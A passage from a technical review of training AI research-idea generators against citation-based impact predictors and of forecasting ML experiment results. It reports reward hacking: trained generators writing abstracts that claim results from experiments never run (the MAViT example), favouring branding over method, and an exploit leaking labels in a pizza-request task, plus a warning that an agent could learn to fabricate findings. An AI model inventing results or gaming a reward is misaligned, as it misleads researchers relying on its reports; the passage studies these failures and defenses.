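Using several comparisons per idea makes the reward less sensitive to single mistakes. If each comparison is right 77.3% of the time and the errors are independent, the average rewards for the four ideas, from best to worst, are 0.77, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.23. These are closer together than they would be without errors, but still in the right order. Repeated comparisons do not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as overrating ideas that mention a popular method.

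### A score from five citation classes

Kale and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the research goal. They object that comparing high-cited with low-cited abstracts lets a predictor rely on surface cues, such as popular topics or the way a paper phrases its results. They used a language model to extract descriptions of the goal and the proposed method from each paper, and instructed it to leave out results, comparisons and claims of superiority. The predictor takes both passages as input and assigns the idea to one of five classes.

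| Class | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | Above 0.32 and below 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to below 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to below 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

If the classes are numbered from 0 to 4 and $\hat y$ is the predicted class, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\hat y}{4} \times 5$$

Each step up the scale raises the reward by the same amount, so moving an idea from "very low" to "low" adds as much as moving it from "high" to "very high", although the second move represents far more citations.

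The predictor assigns a class by estimating the chance that the idea is above the lowest class, then the chance that it is above the second-lowest given that it is above the lowest, and so on. Suppose these estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Multiplying them in turn gives chances of 0.90, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.07 of being above each of the four boundaries. Two of these exceed one half, so the predicted class is 2, or "medium", and the reward is 2.5.

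On 7,496 papers kept out of training, the predictor chose the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for random guessing. It was within one class of the truth 90.6% of the time. The Spearman correlation between its predictions and the truth, which measures how well the two rankings agree, was 0.756.

These apparently strong figures reflect both how well the predictor identifies goals in popular areas and how well it ranks methods for the same goal. Only the second ability helps train the generator, because the goal's contribution to the score is similar for every idea in a GRPO group and mostly cancels out.

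Results from simpler predictors suggest that much of the predictive accuracy comes from the goal. Kale and colleagues trained several standard statistical models on word frequencies, and one reached a Spearman correlation of 0.506 using only the goal and 0.547 using both the goal and the idea. A language model can extract more from the idea than word counts can, so these results don't establish how much the main predictor relies on the goal. The team didn't test the main predictor on several ideas for the same goal, which would be hard to do with the training data because each goal is paired only with the method from its own paper.

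A class score differs from a tournament when ideas are close. If the predictor places all four ideas in the "high" class, they all get 3.75 and the generator learns nothing. If one reaches "very high", it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. These advantages would be the same if the other three were "very low". The trainer can still track the average class score over time, which a tournament doesn't allow. To reduce ties, the trainer could replace the predicted class with its expected value, which is the sum of the four chances. In the example above, that gives 2.05 instead of 2.

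### Training the two generators

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. In training, it wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 such papers. A judge model compared every pair of ideas for the same paper, which took 28 comparisons per paper and about 112,000 in one pass through the data. The team used a smaller judge for these rewards, with 4 billion parameters and a score of 77.3% on the main test, instead of the one that scored 82.7%.

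Kale and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 35,000 papers to reproduce each paper's method from its goal. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO, using four ideas per goal. The predictor and the generator learned from separate sets of papers, which reduced the risk that the generator would earn high scores by repeating ideas the predictor had memorized.

Both teams measured progress by having other language models judge the ideas. Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on whether the trained or the untrained generator had the better idea for each of 200 papers. The larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of these votes, where 50% would mean no improvement. It won 83.0% on 200 papers published after those in its training set. Its average win rate against ideas from the three voting models rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2%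 after.

Kale and colleagues used three models to assess whether each generated idea's expected contribution was at least comparable to that of the original paper's idea. The impact rate is the share of generated ideas that passed.

| Judging model | Untrained generator | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
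| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

### What the gains show

The final impact rate ranged from 19.9% to 81.8% depending on the judging model, so the results don't establish that half of the trained generator's ideas are impactful. The improvement is more reliable than the rate itself, because all three judging models gave the highest rate to the generator trained by reinforcement learning. Kale and colleagues also report a weighted average in which each success counts for one to five points, depending on the original paper's class. The published values don't fit that definition, because 3,860 successes by majority vote would give an average of at least about 0.93, and the reported value is 0.763. The unweighted rates are therefore safer to use.

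The most informative comparison for Scientific Thinker is with a generator that Tong and colleagues trained using the same small judge before it had learned from the citation pairs. That generator won 73.0% of the votes, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on the citation training, which added 8.5 points. On later papers, the citation training added 12.5 points, from 70.5% to 83.0%. The untrained judge already had some skill, scoring 58.1% on the main test, but these results suggest that much of the gain comes from preferences that language models already share.

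The test also closely resembles the reward. The voting models received the same instructions the judge had received during training, which asked which of two papers would have more citations. The win rate is therefore a good measure of whether the generator learned to satisfy that question for models other than its own judge. There is some reason to trust the panel, because its majority vote picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of test pairs, but those pairs were real papers whose abstracts described completed work.

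In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro explained that it favored the trained generator's idea partly for being "better-branded", and in another GLM-5 mentioned the idea's fit with current research trends. These are sensible reasons to expect citations, but they aren't evidence that the method would work. In the other study, the generator's ideas became more detailed after reinforcement learning, with more named components and more steps. The added detail could make the ideas easier to carry out, or just more convincing to a language model.

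Neither team executed any of the ideas, so nobody knows whether training made them better or only more attractive. The earlier experiment with 43 researchers is a reason for caution, because AI ideas that had impressed reviewers as proposals lost their lead once people carried them out. Tong and colleagues suggest implementing a subset of the ideas. Even a small sample would help if it included ideas from before and after training and the people running the experiments didn't know which were which.

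### Results that nobody obtained

Some of the generated ideas also include results from experiments that nobody ran. For example, one abstract by Scientific Thinker proposes a way to make a model explore more during reinforcement learning, then reports that the method recovered more correct answers in tests on mathematics, code generation and scientific problem-solving.

Training does not fully explain the claims of experimental success, because the untrained model's abstract on the same topic also made them. The prompt asked for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and such abstracts normally report results. But the reward did nothing to discourage these claims. The judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, where a strong result is a legitimate reason to expect citations, and it could not check whether a new abstract's results were real.

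Kale and colleagues took more precautions, removing results from the predictor's training text and instructing the generator not to describe expected outcomes or use terms such as "outperforms" and "state-of-the-art". The trained generator still broke both instructions in one sample idea. Given the goal of detecting attempts to fool face recognition with photographs or masks, using several kinds of camera image, it proposed a model called MAViT. It wrote that MAViT achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with much less labeled data than earlier methods, although nobody had built the model. The untrained generator's idea for the same goal contained no such claim.

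A single example can't show how common this is or which stage of training caused it. In another sample, the generator that had only been fine-tuned already wrote that its method "ensures optimal performance". It may have learned to make such claims from ones that the extraction process failed to remove, and reinforcement learning may then have left this tendency unchanged or strengthened it. Neither study counted false claims before and after training, though this would be easy to add.

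A reward that increases when an abstract claims success would be dangerous for training an agent that also runs experiments and reports findings, because the agent would learn that it can skip the experiment and make up a successful result.

Gu and colleagues list unsupported claims of completed experiments among the ways a generator can earn an undeserved reward, and they use two defenses. Before the predictor scores an idea, a separate model rewrites it in neutral language and removes unsupported certainty. Another model then grades the original idea from 0 to 4 on five qualities. One of these is faithfulness, which includes not presenting expected outcomes as established results. For a grade $s$, the penalty is

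$$p = \frac{4 - s}{4}$$

An idea with a faithfulness grade of 1 therefore loses 0.75 points. Training raised the average predicted score of three generators by 0.57 to 1.13 points before penalties, so a false claim could cancel most or all of a typical gain.

To test the defenses, the team removed them one at a time, treating the five quality penalties as a single defense, and asked GPT-5.6 Terra to compare the resulting ideas with those from the full system. It preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with the version without penalties, and in 45 of 76 with the version without the rewriting step. The second result could be due to chance. The first is strong evidence that the penalties helped produce ideas this judge prefers, though the predictor was trained on the same judge's ratings. Because the team removed all the penalties together, the test doesn't show how much the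 faithfulness penalty contributed. It also doesn't show how many false claims remained.

A trainer can also remove claimed results from every generated idea before the predictor scores it. MAViT shows why cleaning the predictor's training data and forbidding such claims in the prompt isn't enough. If the predictor learned from complete abstracts, the trainer would have to retrain it on abstracts without results. Otherwise, it would be scoring a kind of text it had never seen.

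## Checking an impact predictor before training against it

A predictor that gives extra credit for invented results can still do well on an accuracy test, because the test uses real papers, whose results are mostly real. Before using a predictor as a reward, a trainer can run four checks, each requiring more effort than the last. The first is to test the predictor on held-out papers from later years, and the second is to test it on pairs of papers matched by topic and author. The third is to compare its scores with an outcome it was not trained on, and the fourth is to track whether that outcome keeps improving while an agent trains against the predictor.

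### Holding out later years

Testing a predictor on papers published after its training data shows whether it learned anything that still holds when research trends change. Scientific Judge, which Tong and colleagues trained on citation data, passed such a test, but on pairs of papers with large citation gaps. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They trained simple statistical models on AI papers from October 2023 to September 2024, then predicted how many citations each paper from the following year would receive in its first 12 months. They used author and reference statistics as of each paper's publication date to exclude later information.

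| Information given to the model | Spearman correlation | Random pairs ranked correctly (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Author and reference statistics | 0.37 | 63% |
| Title and abstract | 0.46 | 66% |
| Both, plus the text of references and the authors' earlier papers | 0.51 | 68% |
| Best method found by an automated search | 0.53 | 68% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the two rankings behave like rankings of normally distributed variables. A fine-tuned language model might do better than these methods, but most ordinary papers differ by only a few citations, and 68% is probably a more realistic guide to how well a predictor can rank them than Scientific Judge's 83%.

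Testing an impact predictor on papers from later years means little if its language model was trained on those papers. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had several systems write astronomy questions as if at four past dates, then checked the questions against later papers. Questions from a language model working alone were the closest in wording to the later literature at every date, but later papers answered them no more often than they answered questions from random templates. The model seems to have memorized what astronomers later discussed without being able to predict which questions they would resolve. The safest test papers are therefore those published after the language model's training data ends.

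### Matching topic and author

The first row of the table shows why matching is necessary. A model given only the prominence of the authors and references ranks about 63% of pairs correctly. Prominence is useless as a reward, because one generator writes all the ideas in a GRPO group, usually on the same topic.

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs of papers that remove most of these clues. The two papers in a pair come from the same subject category, appeared within the same three months and have very similar content. A language model rewrites each paper as an anonymous proposal with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. Scientific Judge was right on 60.6% of these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. It had scored up to 82.7% on its developers' main test, under a stricter scoring rule.

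The likely causes of the fall are the closer topics and the unfamiliar kind of text, a plan without results. Smaller citation gaps don't explain it, since both tests require the better paper to have about twice as many citations as the other. Recent papers don't explain it either, because the judge did well on papers from 2025 in its developers' test. A trainer should therefore test a predictor on the kind of text the generator will write.

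### Reviews and expert choices

If a predictor has learned something about the quality of ideas, its scores should also agree with judgments other than citations. Scientific Judge reached 88.5% accuracy on conference reviews, but the paired papers had very different ratings. When Xin and colleagues paired accepted with rejected submissions whose average scores could differ by as little as half a point, Scientific Judge's accuracy was 51.6%.

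The same researchers had experts compare 50 ideas written by people with 50 written by language models. Scientific Judge agreed with the experts on only 20% of these pairs. General-purpose reward models did about as badly, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias toward model-written text. Their own predictor scored 98% to 100%, but its training data included pairs of human-written and model-written ideas, so it may partly have learned to recognize a model's style. Recognizing style would not help it rank ideas that all come from one model.

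### Later papers as the outcome

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared a model judge's opinions of 200 ideas with what researchers later published. Two systems based on the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, each proposed 100 ideas across ten AI topics. One started each idea from a published paper and retrieved related work from before June 2023. The other, the baseline, received only the name of the topic. Jiang then collected 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and scored each idea in three steps:

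1. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the 20 papers closest to the idea.
2. Papers with a similarity of at least 0.96 count as matches.
3. The idea gets the impact score of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

As a formula, the score of idea $i$ with matches $M(i)$ is

$$H(i) = \max_{p \in M(i)} \left[0.6\,\hat c(p) + 0.4\,v(p)\right]$$

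where $\hat c(p)$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited, and $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas from 1 to 10.

| Average | With retrieval | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Score from later papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
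| Judge: overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The judge's overall ratings did not differ significantly between the two systems (p = 0.584), but the scores from later papers differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the retrieval system's ideas, the correlation between judged novelty and the later score was −0.29 (approximate 95% interval −0.46 to −0.10). For the baseline's ideas, it was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

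The 2.5-fold gap is weaker evidence about impact than it looks. Most of it comes from how often each system's ideas matched a paper. Among ideas with a match, the average scores were about 0.37 and 0.28, a ratio of 1.3. Citations also seem to have mattered little, since the retrieval system's median score of 0.403 is almost exactly what an idea gets for matching a leading-conference paper with very few citations by the collection's standards. An idea developed from a real paper will naturally resemble other real papers, so the retrieval system had an advantage whether or not its ideas were better. Jiang also chose the 0.96 threshold partly because it separated the systems well. The ratio would have been 1.1 at 0.93 and 3.8 at 0.965.

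The negative correlation with novelty could also arise with a judge that correctly identifies novel ideas. The score rewards conformity with published work, as Jiang acknowledges, and an idea unlike anyone else's will usually match none of it. The judge's ratings of expected impact are a fairer test, since they forecast something closer to the outcome. For the retrieval system, these ratings also correlated negatively with the score, at −0.22, but that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the eight correlations tested. All of these results depend on a single judge.

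Llama-3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have read papers published in those six months. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the model's knowledge to end before the cutoff. Both systems used the same model, so the leak doesn't obviously explain the difference between them, but it may make both look better at prediction than they were.

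Other ways of matching ideas to papers have different faults. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to decide whether a later paper realized an idea. The match rate rose from 0.205 for the most specific ideas to 0.406 for the broadest. Jiang found the opposite problem: vague proposals for "holistic frameworks" often matched nothing. A generator rewarded for matches might therefore learn to be vague under Li and Tang's method and to imitate existing papers under Jiang's.

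Even people find such matches hard to judge. When Mao had two people independently label what later papers had done with each question, their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading language models agreed with each other at 0.60, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking whether different people interpret the labels the same way.

### Expert preferences as the outcome

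When research has no measurable result, expert opinion may be the best outcome available. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical AI safety research from 45 prompts. For each prompt, four of the ten participating safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, which is close to chance. They disagreed for reasons ranging from different expectations about whether a technique would work to one researcher misreading the proposal. Agreement reached 68% for revised judgments with strong reported confidence. The final test kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

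Baig and colleagues estimated expert accuracy using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. These scores favored the same proposal as the label 77% of the time. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Language models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%. The best was Anthropic's Fable 5, which reached 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

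For a trainer, the most worrying result is Fable 5's low accuracy on pairs of proposals that answered the same prompt, because GRPO relies entirely on same-prompt comparisons. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. To average 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. That sample is tiny, and the cause may be fixable. Models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the prompt, which the researchers had been told not to do. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points.

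*TASTE* measures agreement with experts. Their opinions of AI-generated ideas can change greatly once the ideas are executed, so a perfect score would not show that a model can tell which proposals will succeed.

### Why accuracy does not survive optimization

All the checks so far use papers or ideas that nobody wrote to get a high score from the predictor. During training, the agent learns to produce ideas with high scores, and those scores come partly from merit and partly from the predictor's errors.

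Suppose the true value of ideas has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 2. It then ranks about 70% of random pairs correctly, slightly better than the best method in *PreScience*. If $X$ is an idea's true value, $Z$ the error and $\hat X = X + Z$ the predicted score, the expected true value of an idea with score $\hat x$ is

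$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\hat x}{3}$$

Two thirds of a high score is therefore error. The middle columns of the table show the result of keeping only the top-scoring idea out of $n$. The last two columns assume that one idea in a thousand also contains a flaw, such as an invented result, that leads the predictor to give it a score of 10 although its true value is 0.

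| Ideas to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Score, with flaw | True value, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 4.88 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 8.39 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Ordinary noise makes the top-scoring idea look three times as good as it is, but stricter selection still finds better ideas. With the flaw, stricter selection raises the true value at first and then makes it collapse, while the score keeps rising. The flaw would barely affect an accuracy test, because only about two of 1,000 random pairs would include an idea affected by it. Training gives the generator many more chances to find the flaw. Scientific Thinker wrote 32,000 ideas in one pass through its training data, and reinforcement learning makes a successful trick more common once the generator has found it.

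This rise and fall is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of it. They needed a known truth, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of $n$ answers, and tracked the large model's score $R$:

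$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the KL divergence between them), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data for each method. With best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in GRPO, did not improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

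Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), reward scores for counseling and creative writing kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that improved on a list of criteria but got worse in overall comparisons. A stronger judge reduced the decline on medical questions from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale but didn't eliminate it. The criteria left out qualities such as concision, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have missed the decline.

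More data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a model can gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable reward closely followed the predicted square root of $\log M$. If $p$ is 1, expanding Scientific Judge's 720,341 training pairs tenfold would raise the data limit by only about 8%. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect true value. If citations systematically favor fashionable topics, more citation data will teach the predictor the same preference more precisely.

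Supplying a few correct answers during training may be the most effective remedy when a learned reward stops tracking accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its learned reward kept rising. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This remedy is mostly unavailable for impact because citations arrive too late.

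### Watching the outcome during training

The trainer therefore needs a substitute outcome that arrives sooner, such as blind expert comparisons or experiments on a sample of ideas. Before training starts, the trainer can run a small test in which the generator writes 64 ideas for each topic and the predictor picks the highest-scoring idea from the first 1, the first 8 and all 64. Experts then compare the picks without knowing which is which. If they judge the pick from 64 to be no better than the pick from 8, training hard against this predictor is unlikely to help.

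Xin and colleagues ran a small version of this check, with seven ideas for each of 60 topics. Excluding ties, experts preferred their predictor's pick to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a true preference of 60% takes about 194 untied comparisons. The *TASTE* researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. At that pace, two experts would need roughly 130 hours combined. That is a lot of time for one check, but researchers in the earlier study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out a single idea.

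The rehearsal can miss rare flaws. If one idea in a thousand has the flaw in the table, a set of 64 ideas has only about a 6% chance of including one that does. The trainer should therefore repeat the comparison during training, testing saved versions of the generator against the same set of ideas from before training. If the predicted score keeps rising but experts no longer prefer the newer ideas, the trainer should stop and return to the last version that improved the outcome.

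Checking whether high-scoring ideas already exist also helps. A generator could score highly by paraphrasing a famous paper, and current tools may not catch it. When Xin and colleagues gave four automated evaluators 50 ideas taken from published papers, the evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of them as novel. One evaluator retrieved the original paper for 80% of the ideas and still rated every idea as novel.

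### Are citations worth predicting?

A predictor could pass all these checks and still forecast the wrong thing. Citations are a practical target because they are easy to collect. Tong and colleagues also defend them using David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They see citations as such a verdict, less dependent on one person's blind spots than an expert's rating. Citations also reflect the ideas themselves to some extent. In a pilot by Xin and colleagues, people who judged only the ideas chose the same winner as reviews or citations did in 84.5% of 200 comparisons.

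Critics can reply that these judges influence one another, since researchers cite what their colleagues are already discussing. Mao notes that an excellent question may go ignored because no instrument exists to answer it. Matching papers by field also doesn't correct for habits within a field, such as citing the technical report of every well-known model. Ajith and colleagues call citations a limited signal of impact, and their result for author and reference statistics is consistent with the idea that prominence attracts further attention. Because citations accumulate slowly, a predictor also learns a field's past preferences rather than its current ones.

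Someone ranking existing papers can tolerate these faults, because most authors didn't write their papers to exploit a citation model. But a generator trained against the predictor will learn to produce whatever raises predicted citations most easily, and a fashionable topic or a catchy name is easier to produce than a useful method.

Training a predictor on several outcomes can reduce its dependence on citations. Xin and colleagues trained theirs on reviews, citations and artificially constructed comparisons. It scored 67.8% on review pairs and 72.4% on citation pairs, well above Scientific Judge on both, though its training data had the same format as the test pairs and came from similar sources, which gave it an advantage. Combining outcomes makes it harder to raise the score by exploiting a flaw in one of them, unless the others share that flaw. For example, a fashionable topic may well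 attract both favorable reviews and citations.

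## Predicting an experiment's result instead of running it

A trainer can catch a bad result predictor with a day's work, by running the experiment and comparing the result with the prediction, whereas catching a bad impact predictor through citations takes years. Predicting the result is therefore a good substitute when running the experiment would answer the question but there isn't enough hardware to run every candidate.

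Predicting results could save a lot of money. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that asking Claude Opus 5 to forecast 16 proposed experiments costs about $6.30. A typical experiment in the paper's collection used 42.3 GPU-hours, or about $127. Running all 16 would cost about $2,030, while forecasting all 16 and running the three most promising would cost about $390. The value of this saving depends on how often those three include the experiments worth running.

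### How accurate the forecasts are

To measure this, Bansal and colleagues used their collection of 288 ideas. They started with a mediocre solution to each of eight MLE-bench competitions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to each solution, then two further changes to each of the four modified versions, for a total of 12 ideas per model and competition. Half the prompts were for ideas that would improve the score, and half were for plausible ideas that would worsen it. The model that proposed an idea also coded it, and each idea's code ran once, for at most 15 minutes. The analysis covers 269 ideas, because some runs failed and some forecasts were unusable.

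A score change of 0.01 is trivial for taxi fares in dollars but can be large for an accuracy measure. The researchers therefore divided each change by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the score changes from all the ideas for that competition, and set the sign so that improvements were positive. They then gave five models the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and had them predict the new score.

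| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the share of variation that forecasts and outcomes have in common, so 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The slope is how much the forecast rises when the actual change rises by one unit. Every slope is below 1, so all five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average.

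Scaling the forecasts up to correct this would be a mistake, because a forecaster who cannot see everything that affects a result should predict less extreme changes than the ones that occur. Dividing R² by the slope gives how large the actual change tends to be when a model predicts 1σ. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or 0.80σ, so its forecasts were slightly too extreme. The other four models' forecasts were further off, with corresponding values of 0.62σ to 0.72σ.

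Accuracy also varied greatly between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a tabular task to 0.02 on classifying leaves. The two image tasks were the hardest for the best model. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed making one regularization setting ten times as strong to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

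One of Opus 5.5's best forecasts was for a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed. Fable 5.1 suggested adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted +2.96σ, and the run produced +2.75σ. But a request has a giver only if somebody granted it, so the column probably leaks the answer. An accurate result predictor will reward an exploit just as the real metric would.

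The models did not measurably overrate their own ideas, which matters if a developer wants the same model to propose ideas and forecast their results. Longer reasoning helped the strongest models, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. It is unclear how much more the forecasts could improve, because each idea ran only once and no forecaster can predict the random variation in a single run.

### What the top-ranked idea is worth

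According to Bansal and colleagues, when a model ranks many ideas, its top choice achieves on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. That fraction is $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

The rule assumes that forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. Let $Y$ be an idea's actual change, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which its forecast exceeds the average forecast. If the correlation is $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$, then

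$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid z] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma z$$

The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 ideas is about 1.77σ better than the average idea. The highest forecast is also about 1.77 standard deviations above the average forecast, but the idea with that forecast is only 0.70 × 1.77σ, or 1.24σ, better than average. The 1.77 cancels in the ratio of the two gains, so the rule gives the same percentage for any number of ideas.

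Under the same assumption, running several of the top-ranked ideas and keeping the best makes up for much of the forecaster's error. The table shows the expected gain for 16 ideas as a share of the best idea's gain.

| Way of ranking | Run the top one | Run the top three |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 48% |
| Kimi K3's forecasts | 36% | 73% |
| Opus 5.5's forecasts | 70% | 91% |

The gain will often be smaller than this in real queues. Most of the measured changes were close to zero and a few were very large, so the gain may depend on whether the model picks out one unusual idea. The R² of 0.49 also pools eight tasks, while a queue normally comes from one. For GPT-6 Astra on the leaf task, the rule gives only 14%. The researchers also deliberately collected bad ideas as well as good ones, which widened the spread of outcomes. If every idea in a queue is a serious attempt to improve the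 score, the outcomes will probably be closer together and harder to rank.

The gain is also measured against the average idea rather than the existing solution. If the average idea lowers the score by 1.5σ, an idea 1.24σ better than average still lowers it by 0.26σ.

### Ten candidates, one run

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks and paired them into 18,438 comparisons. For each pair, a model used both programs and a report describing the data to predict which program would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex program.

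The models had more trouble picking the best program from a larger set. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked five programs, its first choice was the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under the normal assumption used above, Opus 5.5's R² would correspond to about 75% accuracy on random pairs and Kimi K3's to about 62%. Newer models may therefore do better, though the two tests used different kinds of candidates.

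When the researchers ranked the same pairs by the programs' own validation scores from local runs, the ranking matched the hidden test scores only 72.2% of the time. The forecasts improved on guessing by about half as much as execution did, and they took seconds rather than hours.

ForeAgent, the agent that Zheng and colleagues built on these forecasts, works in a loop:

1. It writes ten candidate improvements to the current program.
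2. DeepSeek-V3.2 compares them in pairs, and the agent acts only on comparisons with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.
3. It runs the single winner and uses the real result to start the next round.

The team compared ForeAgent with AIDE, an agent that repeatedly drafts, debugs and improves programs and runs every one. Each agent made three attempts of up to 12 hours at each of five scientific tasks. ForeAgent explored 3.2 times as many programs on average and reached its peak performance in about a sixth of the time. It improved the hidden test score with 53% of its changes, compared with 30% for AIDE.

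The gain in final quality was less impressive. The average share of human competitors beaten rose from 69.5% to 73.9%, and about four fifths of that rise came from one task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs. On two tasks both agents already beat at least 99% of competitors, and on another ForeAgent did slightly worse. A version that ran the top two candidates in each round averaged only 64.2%, even though the table above suggests that running more candidates should help. The researchers attribute this to noisy validation scores, because running more candidates gave the agent more chances to be misled by them. The low average could also be due to chance, since there were few attempts and their results varied widely.

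### A predictor trained on half a million runs

Zheng and colleagues used general-purpose models, whereas Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model (4 billion parameters) on the logs of 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 MLE-bench tasks. The model, also called MLE-World, reads a program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It first predicts the type of error, if any, and then the program's full printed output, its validation score and whether it would produce a submission. An agent can use a predicted error message to repair a program without running it.

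The team tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks and compared it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training.

| Correct predictions | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 77.9% | 41.1% |
| Type of error, or none | 86.4% | 57.2% |
| Validation score, within 5% | 78.1% | 18.6% |

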